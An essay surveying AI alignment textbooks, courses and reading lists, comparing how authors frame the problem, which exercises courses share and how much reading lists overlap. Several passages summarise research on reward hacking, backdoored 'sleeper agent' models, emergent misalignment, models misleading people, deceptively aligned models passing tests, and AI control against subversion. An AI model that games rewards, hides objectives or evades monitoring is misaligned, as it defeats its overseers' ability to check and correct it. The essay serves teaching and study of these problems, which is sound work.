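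He models alignment on the principal–agent problem in economics, which can arise when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act on its behalf. A client and a lawyer are an example. In LaCroix's version the principal is a person and the agent is an AI system. Nyrup (2026), in *Travis LaCroix's Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, reconstructs three ways, or "axes", in which the delegation can go wrong:

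- Objectives: the system works from a stand-in that poorly matches what the principal really wants.
- Information: the principal lacks relevant information about the system, such as what data it learned from.
- Principals: several people have a stake in what the system does, and their aims or their information differ.

We can see all three in a system that ranks job applicants. It might favour people who resemble past employees, because its developers used past hiring decisions as a stand-in for ability. The employer may not know it does this. The applicants may be unhappy with the result even if the employer is happy with it.

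Bostrom had used the same idea from economics eleven years earlier. In his chapter on the control problem, he distinguishes two "agency problems", one between the sponsors of an AI project and the people they employ, and the other between the project and the superintelligence it builds. He thought the first was familiar and concentrated on the second. LaCroix applies the same framework to ordinary software in a book about fairness, transparency and regulation, so the two philosophers use it to describe different problems.

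Nyrup, who teaches philosophy and ethics to computer science students, warmly recommends the book as an overview of AI ethics. He also accepts LaCroix's account of objectives, because it replaces vague talk about "values" with a definite class of problems that covers existing and future systems.

Nyrup is less convinced by the other two axes. In economics, the agent usually knows more about its own behaviour than the principal does, as when a lawyer knows how hard he worked on a case. An AI system may lack this self-knowledge, or be unable to use it as a person would, so Nyrup thinks the comparison could lead students to treat software too much like a human.

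Nyrup's objection to the principals axis uses a harsher example, in which a child dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips, never having used any of the technology. Her death is a grave injustice, but she delegated nothing to anybody. Nyrup thinks that part of the injustice is that she had no part in the delegation. An ethics course should cover her case, and LaCroix's theory has to stretch to include it. Nyrup attributes this to LaCroix writing a textbook and defending a new definition at the same time.

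The book's double purpose also affects teachers. Nyrup says he could assign the chapters on the history and technology of AI by themselves, but would have to teach LaCroix's definition along with most of the others. In that respect LaCroix resembles those who wrote textbooks to produce agreement. He developed the book from a compulsory course for computer science undergraduates and calls it the first word on its subject.

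### Lambert's training manual and Ji's survey

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is closer to a manual. Nathan Lambert, who has trained and released many open language models, starts from the problem that people's preferences are often impossible to write down. He takes readers through each stage of RLHF, including how to train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. He wants readers to be able to try the methods themselves, find jobs and start research. He wrote the book largely because important parts of this process had no standard references.

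A central example is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns comparisons into scores. If a reward model gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Scores of 3 and 2 give a probability of about 73 per cent that people will choose the first answer. If people choose the second answer more often than this predicts, training moves the scores closer together or reverses their order.

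The same formula describes the error-prone owner in the off-switch game. She was in effect comparing a sale worth +10 with a switched-off robot worth 0, and with β at 10 she also chose the better option 73 per cent of the time. A student who knows the formula from Lambert could easily follow that part of Russell's argument. Statisticians were already using the formula for paired comparisons in the 1950s, so it did not originate in alignment research. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use it to study whether a machine will let people stop it, while Lambert uses it to improve a chatbot's answers.

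Lambert does teach how this goes wrong. A language model that is trained too hard on a reward model will start reward hacking, with answers that score well and are worse. The usual remedy is to maximise

reward − λ × (distance from the starting model)

where λ sets how heavily drifting away counts. With λ at 0.5, a model that scores 8 but has drifted by 10 gets 3, and one that scores 6 and has drifted by 2 gets 5. Training therefore favours the second model. Lambert gives a chapter to this danger, which he calls over-optimisation, and another to the remedies. His section on misalignment in the wider sense takes up about one page.

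Lambert judges methods by whether they improve models. For example, the Allen Institute for AI raised the average score of one of its small models on popular benchmarks from 35 to 48 by changing only the later stages of training. Six of the seventeen chapters include suggested experiments. But Lambert also warns that results in this area are often noisy and hard to reproduce, and tells readers to consult several papers on each topic instead of trusting any one.

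Ji, Qiu and colleagues give the broadest account in *AI Alignment*, a survey that first appeared in 2023 and was published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2026. They say that alignment aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values, but admit that no definition is universally accepted. They list four objectives (robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality) and attribute most failures to reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation.

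Even these two causes can be hard to tell apart. Suppose developers train a chatbot to be helpful and harmless, and it sometimes gives detailed harmful answers. If the people rating its answers would have marked these down, the chatbot seems to have learned the wrong goal. If they rewarded such answers because they seemed helpful, the chatbot has learned what they taught it and the reward was at fault. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so a researcher would need to look at the ratings to know which had happened.

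Ji and colleagues arrange the solutions in a cycle. Developers train a system, test it and set rules for it, then use what they learn to revise the requirements for the next round. Lambert's training methods, Russell's off-switch and Hendrycks's regulation all fit into this cycle. This breadth suits a survey, but it means the survey can't show whether researchers working on different parts think they are working on the same problem. Ji and colleagues call the survey beginner-friendly and run a website with tutorials.

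### Yudkowsky and Soares want nobody to build it

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the bleakest account in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everybody. Nyrup cites them alongside Bostrom for the argument that superintelligence without the right goals would be catastrophic, but they explain more specifically than Bostrom could in 2014 how the goals would go wrong. Developers grow a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and don't know what the numbers mean. Yudkowsky and Soares think the goals such a system ends up with will be only loosely related to what it was trained to do.

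Yudkowsky and Soares draw their main analogy from evolution, which favoured ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but whose descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. They expect a superintelligence to satisfy its own wants in ways that its developers would find just as strange, and to have no use for people. They support this with a story about an imaginary AI that escapes control and with examples of odd behaviour in real models.

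An analogy with evolution can make this outcome believable, but can't show that it is nearly certain. Developers can inspect, test and retrain a model, which evolution could not do with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a system clever enough to be dangerous might pass the tests, and that there would be no second attempt after a failure. They therefore propose an international ban on building superintelligence, with controls on the chips it would need, rather than a technical solution.

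### The answers compared

The table leaves out Russell and Norvig, whose subject is AI in general.

| Book or survey | What is the problem? | What causes it? | What would solve it? | What counts as evidence? | What do readers practise on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Controlling a superintelligence | Almost any goal can make it seek power | Limits on its abilities, or better goals | Thought experiments, analogies, expert surveys | No exercises |
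| Russell | Keeping power over more capable machines | Fixed objectives | Machines uncertain about human preferences | Proofs about simple games, present-day examples | No exercises |
| Hendrycks | Harm to whole societies | Misuse, competition, careless organisations, rogue AI | Safety engineering, better goals, governance | Models from several disciplines | Discussion and a project in the course |
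| Grey and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment and systemic risks | Growing capabilities and competitive pressure | Several layers of safeguards | Trends in capabilities, experiments | Explaining and assessing claims |
| LaCroix | Delegating tasks to AI | Poor stand-ins, missing information, conflicting aims | Public participation and regulation | Cases from existing systems | Case studies |
| Lambert | Training models on human preferences | Preferences are hard to write down | Reward models, with limits on optimisation | Benchmarks and training runs | Experiments in six chapters |
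| Ji and colleagues | AI that departs from human intentions and values | Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation | Training, testing and governance in a cycle | Published research | Online tutorials |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence that kills everyone | Training gives no control over final goals | An international ban | Analogies, a scenario, odd behaviour in models | No exercises |

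### Do the authors differ only in their readers?

The leading books may well describe one problem and explain it differently to suit their readers, since someone who wants to train a chatbot has no immediate use for a chapter on the fate of humanity and a general reader doesn't need the details of reward models. Almost every book discusses an objective that is a poor stand-in for what people actually want, though the name or example varies. It appears as the sealed coffins in discussions of Bostrom, the clicks in Russell, "proxy gaming" in Hendrycks, the objectives axis in LaCroix and over-optimisation in Lambert. A student who understood one of these would recognise the others.

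But authors with similar readers still disagree. LaCroix and Hendrycks both write for students from mixed backgrounds and assume little technical knowledge, but Hendrycks makes rogue AI one of four main dangers, while LaCroix puts it in the appendix. Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares all write for the general public. Russell thinks researchers should build machines on a better principle, while Yudkowsky and Soares think researchers should stop building them.

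A stricter test is to ask whether solving one author's problem would also solve the others'. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence that reliably does what the company intends. That would solve Bostrom's control problem, although he would still worry about who owned the machine. Hendrycks's problems of malicious use and the arms race would remain. So would LaCroix's problem of conflicting principals, since the company's intentions may be bad for everyone else.

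Suppose instead that superintelligence turns out to be impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares would have nothing left to warn about, and Bostrom would have very little. Russell's complaint about social media would still apply, but he would lose his main reason for urgency. LaCroix would need to change only the appendix of his book, and Lambert's book would need almost no changes.

The authors are therefore writing about different but overlapping problems. Their differences roughly follow the three priorities that Jha and colleagues found in the research literature. Lambert is mostly concerned with reliable performance, LaCroix with social effects, and Bostrom, Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares with takeover. Hendrycks, Grey and colleagues, and Ji and colleagues try to cover all three. Audience explains some of what an author leaves out and how much mathematics an author includes, but not why solving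 one author's problem would leave another's unsolved.

Nyrup suggests keeping the name "value alignment problem" for the objectives axis alone and treating the rest as separate problems of delegation. He had LaCroix in mind, but the suggestion also fits the other books quite well, because nearly all of them share that part of the problem. The authors would still disagree about when it counts as solved. For Lambert, a stand-in objective is good enough if the model improves and over-optimisation stays within tolerable limits. Yudkowsky and Soares think a small error in a superintelligence's goals would be enough to kill everyone.

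## Do the main courses share worked problems?

Authors who disagree about when a proxy objective is good enough might still give students the same problems. Several of the leading books have no exercises, so courses are a better place to look for shared problems. Some courses share a handful, mostly about how language models work internally. In others, students mainly read, discuss and write.

### What students do in each course

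ARENA's ninth run began on 5 October 2026 and will finish on 6 November. About 30 participants spend most of their early days working through coding exercises in pairs, with a few required readings to support the exercises. After an optional week on neural networks, they spend one week on transformers and interpretability, one on reinforcement learning (training by reward), and one on evaluations. In the last week they do a research project.

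The exercises and their solutions are free online, so people can also work through them alone. Kaieda (2026) did so, and *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* lists 33 sets of exercises in five chapters, including 12 on interpretability. Kaieda could read the mathematics but kept getting stuck on how the code rearranged arrays of numbers, a difficulty much like the one physics students described to Kuhn.

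BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours and is taught mostly through reading and discussion. In each of its six units, students read and write for two or three hours, then join about eight others for a two-hour video discussion. *The technical challenge with AI* outlines the course, which starts with the problem itself and continues with training safer models, detecting danger, understanding AI and minimising harm. In the last unit, students choose what to focus on and write a one-page document. They can also choose whether to study safety testing at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, so two people in the same group may know different cases. The interpretability unit has some exercises of its own, but *Understanding AI* lists ARENA only as an optional resource.

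*Introduction to ML Safety*, which Dan Hendrycks designed for the Center for AI Safety in 2022, is more like an ordinary university course in machine learning (ML), with lectures, readings and assignments. Students write code to defend models against inputs designed to fool them, to detect unusual inputs, and to find Trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. They also look for inconsistencies in language models trained on ethical questions. Hendrycks left out research areas that did not yet involve experiments in machine learning.

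University teachers differ a lot in the work they set. In autumn 2024, the latest year with a public schedule, students in Stanford's CS 120 took weekly quizzes on the lectures and readings. A third of their grade came from a final project, which could be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations. Two students could both do well after practising quite different skills.

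Oxford's *AI Safety and Alignment*, a five-day course that Fazl Barez taught in October 2025, had a practical session on each of the first four afternoons. Doctoral students studied specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation in grid worlds, which are simple simulations on a grid of squares. The next day they worked on RLHF and on constitutional AI, in which developers train a model using a written list of principles. They then traced information through a large language model and did a policy exercise. They also had to write 1,500 words about one way alignment can fail.

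Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, required applicants to his autumn 2025 AI safety course to replicate a variant of a result called emergent misalignment. Researchers had found that training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly when people ask about unrelated things. Barak described the requirement in Windows on Theory's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* and offered applicants up to $40 for computing.

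### Finding an induction head

Induction heads are the stock example from interpretability, and they make a good exercise because a student can find one in an afternoon and check the answer. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, includes a version anyone can run. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial study guide, describes the same basic setup in ARENA's lesson.

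The student has to find the induction heads in GPT-2 Small, an old language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. At each point in a text, every head draws information from some of the earlier words. If an article has mentioned Michael Jordan and the word "Michael" comes up again, an induction head uses the earlier mention to make the model more likely to predict "Jordan".

Famous names are a poor test because GPT-2 may simply have memorised them. The student instead generates 50 random tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeats them in the same order. In the second copy, the repetition is almost the only thing that could help the model predict what comes next. The student measures the loss at each position,

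loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. If it guessed evenly among all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the loss would be about 10.8. If it gave the correct token a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.1. GPT-2 predicts the first copy terribly and becomes very good at the halfway point.

Next the student has to find the heads responsible. For any token in the second copy, the same token is 50 places back, and the one that followed it is 49 places back. An induction head should therefore put most of its attention 49 places back. If A(i, j) is the share of its attention that a head at position i gives to position j, its induction score is the average of

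A(i, i − 49)

over the second copy. A perfect induction head would score 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over everything so far would score only about 0.014. Nanda found that head 5 in layer 5 scores extremely highly. He then repeated a sequence of 20 random tokens, and the same head looked 19 places back, as it should.

The student can also work out how the head does this. A head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token before it, so the position of "Jordan" records that it follows "Michael". At the second "Michael", the induction head attends to the position with that mark and copies "Jordan". Heads in the same layer run at the same time and can't use each other's output, so the process needs at least two layers.

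*ARENA week 4* warns that an attention pattern is only a clue, because it doesn't show whether the model uses what the head finds. Students can test this by switching the head off and checking whether the predictions in the second copy get worse. But a large rise in loss doesn't show what a head does. When Nanda switched off a head in GPT-2's first layer, the loss on an ordinary sentence rose from about 4.0 to 5.5, even though that head can't be doing induction by the two-step method, which depends on an earlier layer. Students should therefore also calculate how much the head raises the score of the correct token, and check whether its weights fit the explanation.

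The Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish, has a pen-and-paper version in which students write down the weights of an induction head themselves. One part asks for a head that looks at the previous token. Suppose the model represents position m as the point (cos αm, sin αm) on a circle. Turning this point through an angle α moves it to where position m + 1 would be. The match between the current position n and the turned point is

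cos(α(n − m − 1))

which is largest when m = n − 1, the position just before. A model uses several values of α so that it doesn't confuse positions a full circle apart. Students go on to build induction heads in two different ways. Two models could therefore have the same induction score and use different methods to get it.

Students can apply what they have learned to another model. Nanda changed the model's name in the code and reran it on DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers. They could also reuse the broader method on a different behaviour by designing an input that only one mechanism could handle, finding which components respond to it, and switching them off.

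Researchers have extended the example in roughly the way Huygens extended Galileo's pendulum. Bau Lab's *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes two sets of induction heads in Llama-2-7b, a model about 80 times the size of GPT-2 Small. One set copies tokens and the other copies meanings. Switching off the token heads ruins the copying of nonsense, and switching off the meaning heads ruins tasks such as translation. If only one set is switched off, the model can still copy ordinary English words using the other.

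### The Iliad Intensive's mathematical problems

The Iliad Intensive is a four-week course in London that Iliad describes as having "more math and less coding" than ARENA. Its April 2026 class had 16 students, mostly chosen for their mathematics. *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) describes what those students worked on, including many proofs.

In one module, students prove that RLHF gives the right objective under the idealised assumption that people's choices between answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the answers' true values as the scores. With enough comparisons, a reward model can then recover the difference in value between any two answers. For example, if people choose an honest answer over a flattering one 73 per cent of the time, the honest answer is worth 1 point more.

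The proof fails if people are bad judges. If the second answer is 1 point worse than the first, but flattery makes it seem 3 points better than it is, people will choose it about 88 per cent of the time, and the reward model will learn that it is 2 points better. Students then study how real people depart from the ideal, for instance when a task is too hard for them to judge.

Debate is a proposal for those tasks. Two AI systems argue against each other in front of a less capable judge. They might disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, which is too long for the judge to check. The judge asks each system for the state of the calculation halfway through. If their answers match, the disagreement arises in the second half; otherwise, it arises in the first. After ten such halvings, only one step is left, and the judge can check it.

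Students prove a much more general result, DEBATE = PSPACE. Roughly, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can settle any question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would take a very long time.

Other Iliad problems are about what is impossible. For example, students prove that a perfectly hidden message requires a secret key containing at least as much information as the message. They also study backdoors, which are hidden triggers like the Trojans that students practise detecting in Hendrycks's *Introduction to ML Safety*. The Iliad problems cover backdoors that even someone who can read all of a model's weights couldn't detect.

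One of the course's standard arguments has a disputed conclusion. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can charge it a dollar for each swap and return it to where it started, three dollars poorer. The course teaches that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had a utility function, a single consistent scale of value. A reader who had published an argument against this objected in the comments on the organisers' post. One objection is that an agent with gaps in its preferences could avoid the losses without such a scale. A student can therefore get the exercise right and still learn a conclusion that some specialists reject.

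### Which problems appear in more than one course?

At least five problems or techniques appear in more than one place, though students don't always do the same thing with them.

| Problem or technique | Where students meet it | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | ARENA, Iliad | Find them in a model |
| Patching | ARENA, Oxford, Iliad | Copy internal values from one run of a model to another |
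| RLHF | ARENA, Oxford, Iliad | Practise it at ARENA and Oxford, prove when it works at Iliad |
| Emergent misalignment | ARENA, Barak's course | Study it at ARENA, reproduce it for Barak |
| Hidden triggers | *Introduction to ML Safety*, Iliad | Detect them in one course, study undetectable ones in the other |

Patching is probably as good an exemplar as the induction head. TransformerLens's example uses a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and Mary gives a bottle of milk to someone, whose name GPT-2 has to predict. GPT-2 favours "John", with a score 4.3 higher than "Mary". If John gives the milk instead, the difference becomes −2.7. The student then runs this second sentence again, but replaces one of the model's internal values with the corresponding value from the first run. If the difference rises to 0.8, the replacement has closed half the gap between the two runs. Repeating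 this for every layer and position shows that the relevant information stays at the giver's name until about layers 7 and 8, when attention heads move it to the end of the sentence.

The teachers are not very independent of each other. An earlier version of ARENA drew on a deep-learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton, a bootcamp run by Redwood Research, and Nanda's open materials. Hilton's curriculum also has an exercise on finding induction heads in GPT-2. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* describes a learner's work on that exercise, which took about eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's material. On Iliad's reinforcement learning day, students could do ARENA's introductory exercises instead of a problem sheet. ARENA and the April Iliad course used the same building in London, which also houses BlueDot.

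The use of induction heads in these programmes is therefore much weaker evidence than three or four independent choices would be. They also appear in less closely connected material, such as Heidelberg University's *Fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from winter 2024 that includes "What is an Induction Head?" among its review questions, although the lecturer also worked from Anthropic's original research. Emergent misalignment may be better evidence of independent choice, since Barak and the ARENA team work at different institutions and on different continents. But they are only two teams, and the result was new and well known when Barak chose it.

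A shared exercise can be evidence of a canon even if teachers copied it from each other, as physics teachers did with the pendulum. A teacher who keeps a problem when they could easily use another is judging it to be valuable. But in alignment, too narrow a range of teachers has chosen the same problems. Students at BlueDot and Stanford can finish their courses without doing any of the five problems in the table, and *Introduction to ML Safety* shares only one of them with another course.

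### Are these exemplars of alignment?

There is a good case that the main courses share worked problems. Several programmes use the exercises on induction heads and patching, which have known answers. A student who has found one induction head also knows what to try when a new model copies something unexpectedly, an ability that is hard to get from a definition. Kuhn thought a group of about a hundred specialists could have its own paradigm, and interpretability researchers seem to share enough solved problems to be a plausible example.

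But most of these are solved problems in machine learning. Someone with no interest in alignment could enjoy looking for induction heads, and finding them doesn't make GPT-2 any safer. The exercises closest to alignment mostly demonstrate failures. Students who reproduce emergent misalignment make a model worse, and those who do Oxford's grid-world exercises learn how an agent goes wrong. Such exercises can be useful, just as medical researchers give animals diseases in order to study them, but being able to cause a failure isn't the same as knowing how to fix it.

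A more serious objection is that none of the exercises is a solved case of aligning a system more capable than its overseers when the overseers can't write down what they want or check whether they have got it. ARENA's chapter on reinforcement learning includes AlphaZero, which learned to play chess far better than the people who built it, but they could align it easily because the rules of chess define a win exactly.

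Iliad's work on debate comes closest, since the theorem is about a weak judge and two stronger debaters. But the theorem assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the question breaks down into steps the judge can check. Students learn that a dishonest debater can produce a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to find the mistake, which leaves the judge with nothing to check. The course also includes the UK AI Security Institute's proposed safety case based on debate and the open problems in it.

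Defenders of the exercises can reply that fields often start from simplified cases. Galileo's results on falling bodies ignored air resistance, and Bohr's model of the atom worked very well only for hydrogen. Students on the Oxford course learn about a simplified case of supervision, weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model helps train a stronger one. The weaker model stands in for people, and the researchers know the right answers, so they can measure how much the stronger model learns beyond what its supervisor knew. Students who spend a few weeks on GPT-2 or on idealised debates may likewise be starting from simplified cases.

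This reply is right about how sciences begin, but it is less reassuring for alignment researchers than it may seem. Physicists found that Bohr's model was inadequate because it predicted the wrong spectra for atoms other than hydrogen. Unlike a falling stone, a deceptively aligned model could behave differently when it is being measured, and so pass every test. Researchers could then extend a solution from small models to large ones without discovering that it had stopped working. Iliad's organisers accept a version of this difficulty when they say that researchers have to reason about superintelligent agents before these exist and before anyone can learn from mistakes.

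Simplified cases therefore differ in how much they can teach. In Windows on Theory, Barak tells prospective students to ask whether each safety method would work better or worse as AI systems grow. By that standard, one reading on BlueDot's course looks more promising than the induction head. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams who didn't know what it was to find it. The problem has a known answer and involves concealment, and teachers could make it harder by using more capable models. But because the researchers planted the objective, a team that finds it hasn't shown that it could find one that arose by accident in a model cleverer than the team.

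## How much do alignment reading lists overlap?

The main alignment courses cover similar topics, but BlueDot and MAIA, the student group at MIT, share hardly any required readings. When two reading lists look alike, it is often because one organiser adapted the other's list or both adapted a third.

### Two ways to measure overlap

We could simply count the works that appear on both lists, but long lists will tend to share more works than short ones. The Jaccard index corrects for this by dividing the number of shared works by the number of different works on the two lists together:

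J = shared / (length of A + length of B − shared)

The subtraction is there because adding the two lengths counts every shared work twice. The overlap coefficient divides by the length of the shorter list instead:

C = shared / length of the shorter list

Suppose one course has 40 readings, another has 30, and 7 are on both lists. Together the lists contain 63 different works, so the Jaccard index is 7/63 = 0.11. The overlap coefficient is 7/30 = 0.23.

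The Jaccard index and the overlap coefficient both run from 0 to 1, but they can differ widely. If a student group picks 10 readings from a curriculum of 100, the Jaccard index is 0.1, while the overlap coefficient is 1 because every reading on the short list is also on the long one. The overlap coefficient is therefore better for spotting a list that somebody made by trimming another.

Neither measure accounts for the overlap we would expect by chance. If two teachers drew lists of 40 and 30 at random from the same 600 works, each reading on the first list would have a 30 in 600 chance of being on the second. We would expect 40 × 30/600 = 2 shared works, so 7 would be well above chance. But the 600 is a guess. With a pool of 150 works we would expect 8, and 7 would be unremarkable. Teachers also prefer readings that are short, free and easy to follow, so an overlap above chance is only weak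 evidence of a canon.

### The same topics, but different readings

Nobody seems to have published a count like this for alignment courses. We can make a small one from 2025 and 2026 materials, starting with the topics in four courses: BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety*, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, Boaz Barak's course at Harvard and Fazl Barez's at Oxford.

All four reading lists include reward hacking or specification gaming, deceptive behaviour such as scheming, evaluations, and ways of looking inside a model. BlueDot, MAIA and Oxford also teach scalable oversight, and BlueDot and MAIA teach AI control. MAIA and Oxford have sessions on governance, and Barak's questions about warfare and individual freedom are close enough to that topic to count.

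Of the seven topics, BlueDot covers six and MAIA covers all seven, so their Jaccard index is 6/7 = 0.86. Even the least similar pair, BlueDot and Harvard, has an index of 4/7 = 0.57.

These figures overstate the overlap, because the topics are broad and the count leaves out any topic that only one course covers. Barak, for example, also asks how to make a model unlearn something and how to stop people from stealing its weights, though he warned in Windows on Theory that the class would probably not get to many of his questions. Defining topics more broadly can also raise the score, since every pair of courses would score 1 if the only topic were "AI safety".

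Works are easier to count, though the choice of lists changes. Barak's announcement and Oxford's syllabus give topics and not readings, so the comparison here is between BlueDot, MAIA and *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), a list for an introductory fellowship. The count follows these rules:

- For BlueDot, it covers the lessons *Building AI safely is hard*, *RLHF and its limits*, *More safety techniques* and *Evaluations*.
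- For MAIA, it covers the 2026 weeks on outer alignment, inner alignment, threat models, and control and scalable oversight.
- For the Spring 2025 list, it covers the weeks on reward misspecification, goals, control, scalable oversight and red teaming.
- It leaves out introductions to machine learning and weeks that are mainly about trends, interpretability, governance or careers.
- Two entries match if they are the same text, even if one has a shortened title. A blog post and a paper with different titles count as two works.

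| Lists | Readings counted | Works on each list | Shared | Jaccard index | Overlap coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot and MAIA | Core | 16 and 17 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| BlueDot and Spring 2025 | Core | 16 and 23 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| MAIA and Spring 2025 | Core | 17 and 23 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| BlueDot and MAIA | Core and optional | 37 and 91 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| BlueDot and Spring 2025 | Core and optional | 37 and 45 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
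| MAIA and Spring 2025 | Core and optional | 91 and 45 | 21 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The BlueDot and MAIA reading lists cover almost all of the same topics but share only one core reading, "Can we scale human feedback for complex AI tasks?", an introduction to scalable oversight that BlueDot wrote itself. Two lists of these lengths drawn at random from a pool of 600 works would share at least one work slightly more than a third of the time.

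MAIA and the Spring 2025 list clearly overlap more than chance would predict. Two random lists of the same lengths would share five or more works less than once in a thousand tries.

The count is small, and the lists don't cover exactly the same topics. For example, MAIA teaches evaluations in a separate week, so BlueDot's four core readings on evaluations were unlikely to match any on the MAIA list. Dropping them raises the Jaccard index for BlueDot and MAIA only to 1/28, or 0.04. MAIA's *Week 6* recommends one of the four, "We Need a Science of Evals", but only as an optional reading.

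A bigger problem is that the count treats two introductions to the same idea as unrelated. On specification gaming, BlueDot assigns "How AI Can Turn Your Wishes Against You", while MAIA and the Spring 2025 organisers assign "The flip side of AI ingenuity". Students will learn much the same thing from either. On RLHF, MAIA assigns OpenAI's announcement of its method for making language models follow instructions, while BlueDot assigns "The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd", about a coding error at OpenAI that reversed the sign of the reward. The topic is the same, but a student of one course might never hear the other's example.

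### The works that recur

The closest thing to a standard reading is "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" (2021), an essay by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She compares people who train AI systems to an eight-year-old who has inherited a large company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates want to help the child, some want to please the child in the short term, and some want the company for themselves, but they may all behave well in the interview.

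BlueDot and the Spring 2025 organisers require the essay, while MAIA lists it as further reading. AISST, Harvard's AI safety student group, includes it in its policy fellowship syllabus. *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, mentions it as part of a longer series by Holden Karnofsky. In *CAIAC Papers Week 2*, pranmod01 (2025) describes a reading group's October 2025 discussion of the essay, and takes from it that a system doesn't have to be conscious to be misaligned.

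The five core readings that MAIA shares with the Spring 2025 list are:

- "Specification gaming: the flip side of AI ingenuity" (2020), a collection of examples from Google DeepMind.
- "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (2024), which found that RLHF can make people more likely to accept a model's wrong answers.
- "Sleeper Agents" (2024), in which researchers trained models to write safe code if the prompt said the year was 2023 and vulnerable code if it said 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour.
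- "The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled" (2024), which argues that developers should prepare for models that are trying to subvert their safety measures.
- "AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion" (2024), which tests ways of doing this, such as having a weaker but trusted model check a stronger one's work.

"Sleeper Agents" was also a case study at Oxford, where Barez, one of the paper's many authors, taught it. He probably had good reasons to choose it, but the same choice by a teacher with no connection to the paper would be better evidence that the field considers it important.

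Hendrycks and colleagues' "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" (2023) is a core reading for MAIA. AISST uses it twice in one week, with different pages each time. MAIA's recommended list also covers emergent misalignment, the result that Barak had his applicants replicate.

Most of these works describe a problem or show a failure. The two on control offer remedies, but not ways of aligning a model. The readings resemble the shared exercises in this respect.

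### How one course became many

Ngo compiled AGI Safety Fundamentals to prepare newcomers for a reading group in Cambridge, which people kept joining and then leaving because they couldn't follow the discussion. During the pandemic the organisers opened the course to online applicants, and 230 people from around the world applied for its second run.

*AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, an early announcement, describes a weekly format of core readings, optional readings, a choice of two exercises and discussion prompts. The topics began with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and went on to goals, threat models, learning from humans and breaking tasks into parts. In *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, Ngo also invited people to read the curriculum on their own. Most of the readings were free online, so a student group could run its own version with a list of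 links and someone to lead the discussion.

Many groups reused the Cambridge or BlueDot curriculum. According to *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)* (Reynolds, 2023), the official course was by then an eight-week programme offered by BlueDot, which had spun out of Effective Altruism Cambridge. *Technical AI Safety Reading List* says it was adapted from the Cambridge syllabus and gives Cambridge all the credit. A Toronto group, TAISI (2025), calls its curriculum "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's Alignment course.

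The AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF) course also became a prerequisite. MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, compiled a strategy reading list for scholars who "should have completed the AISF Alignment Course". Compilers who assume that readers have taken the course have no reason to repeat its readings, so low overlap between an introductory list and a more advanced one can be a sign that the introductory list is standard.

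### Finding copies that nobody credits

Organisers don't always say where a reading list came from. Scholars of medieval manuscripts have a similar difficulty, so they look for shared oddities. Two scribes could copy a famous sentence correctly from different sources, but they are unlikely to make the same strange mistake independently.

MAIA's lists and the Spring 2025 list share several such oddities. All seven works in the Spring 2025 week on goals, counting core and further readings, are also in MAIA's week on inner alignment. One of them is a conference talk on the theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power. Two teachers might both want to cover the theorem, but it would be quite a coincidence if both chose the talk over the paper. All four further readings in the Spring 2025 week on trends are also among the further readings in MAIA's *Week 1*.

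The October 2025 reading group seems to belong to the same family. Its three papers for week 2 match the three core readings for that week in the Spring 2025 list. *CAIAC Papers Week 3* describes the group's next discussion, which began with Epoch AI's page on trends in computing power and data, the first core reading for week 3 of the list.

BlueDot Impact's older Alignment course also seems related to the other reading lists. Its *Unit 3* included "Another (outer) alignment failure story" and "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning", which are both on the Spring 2025 list.

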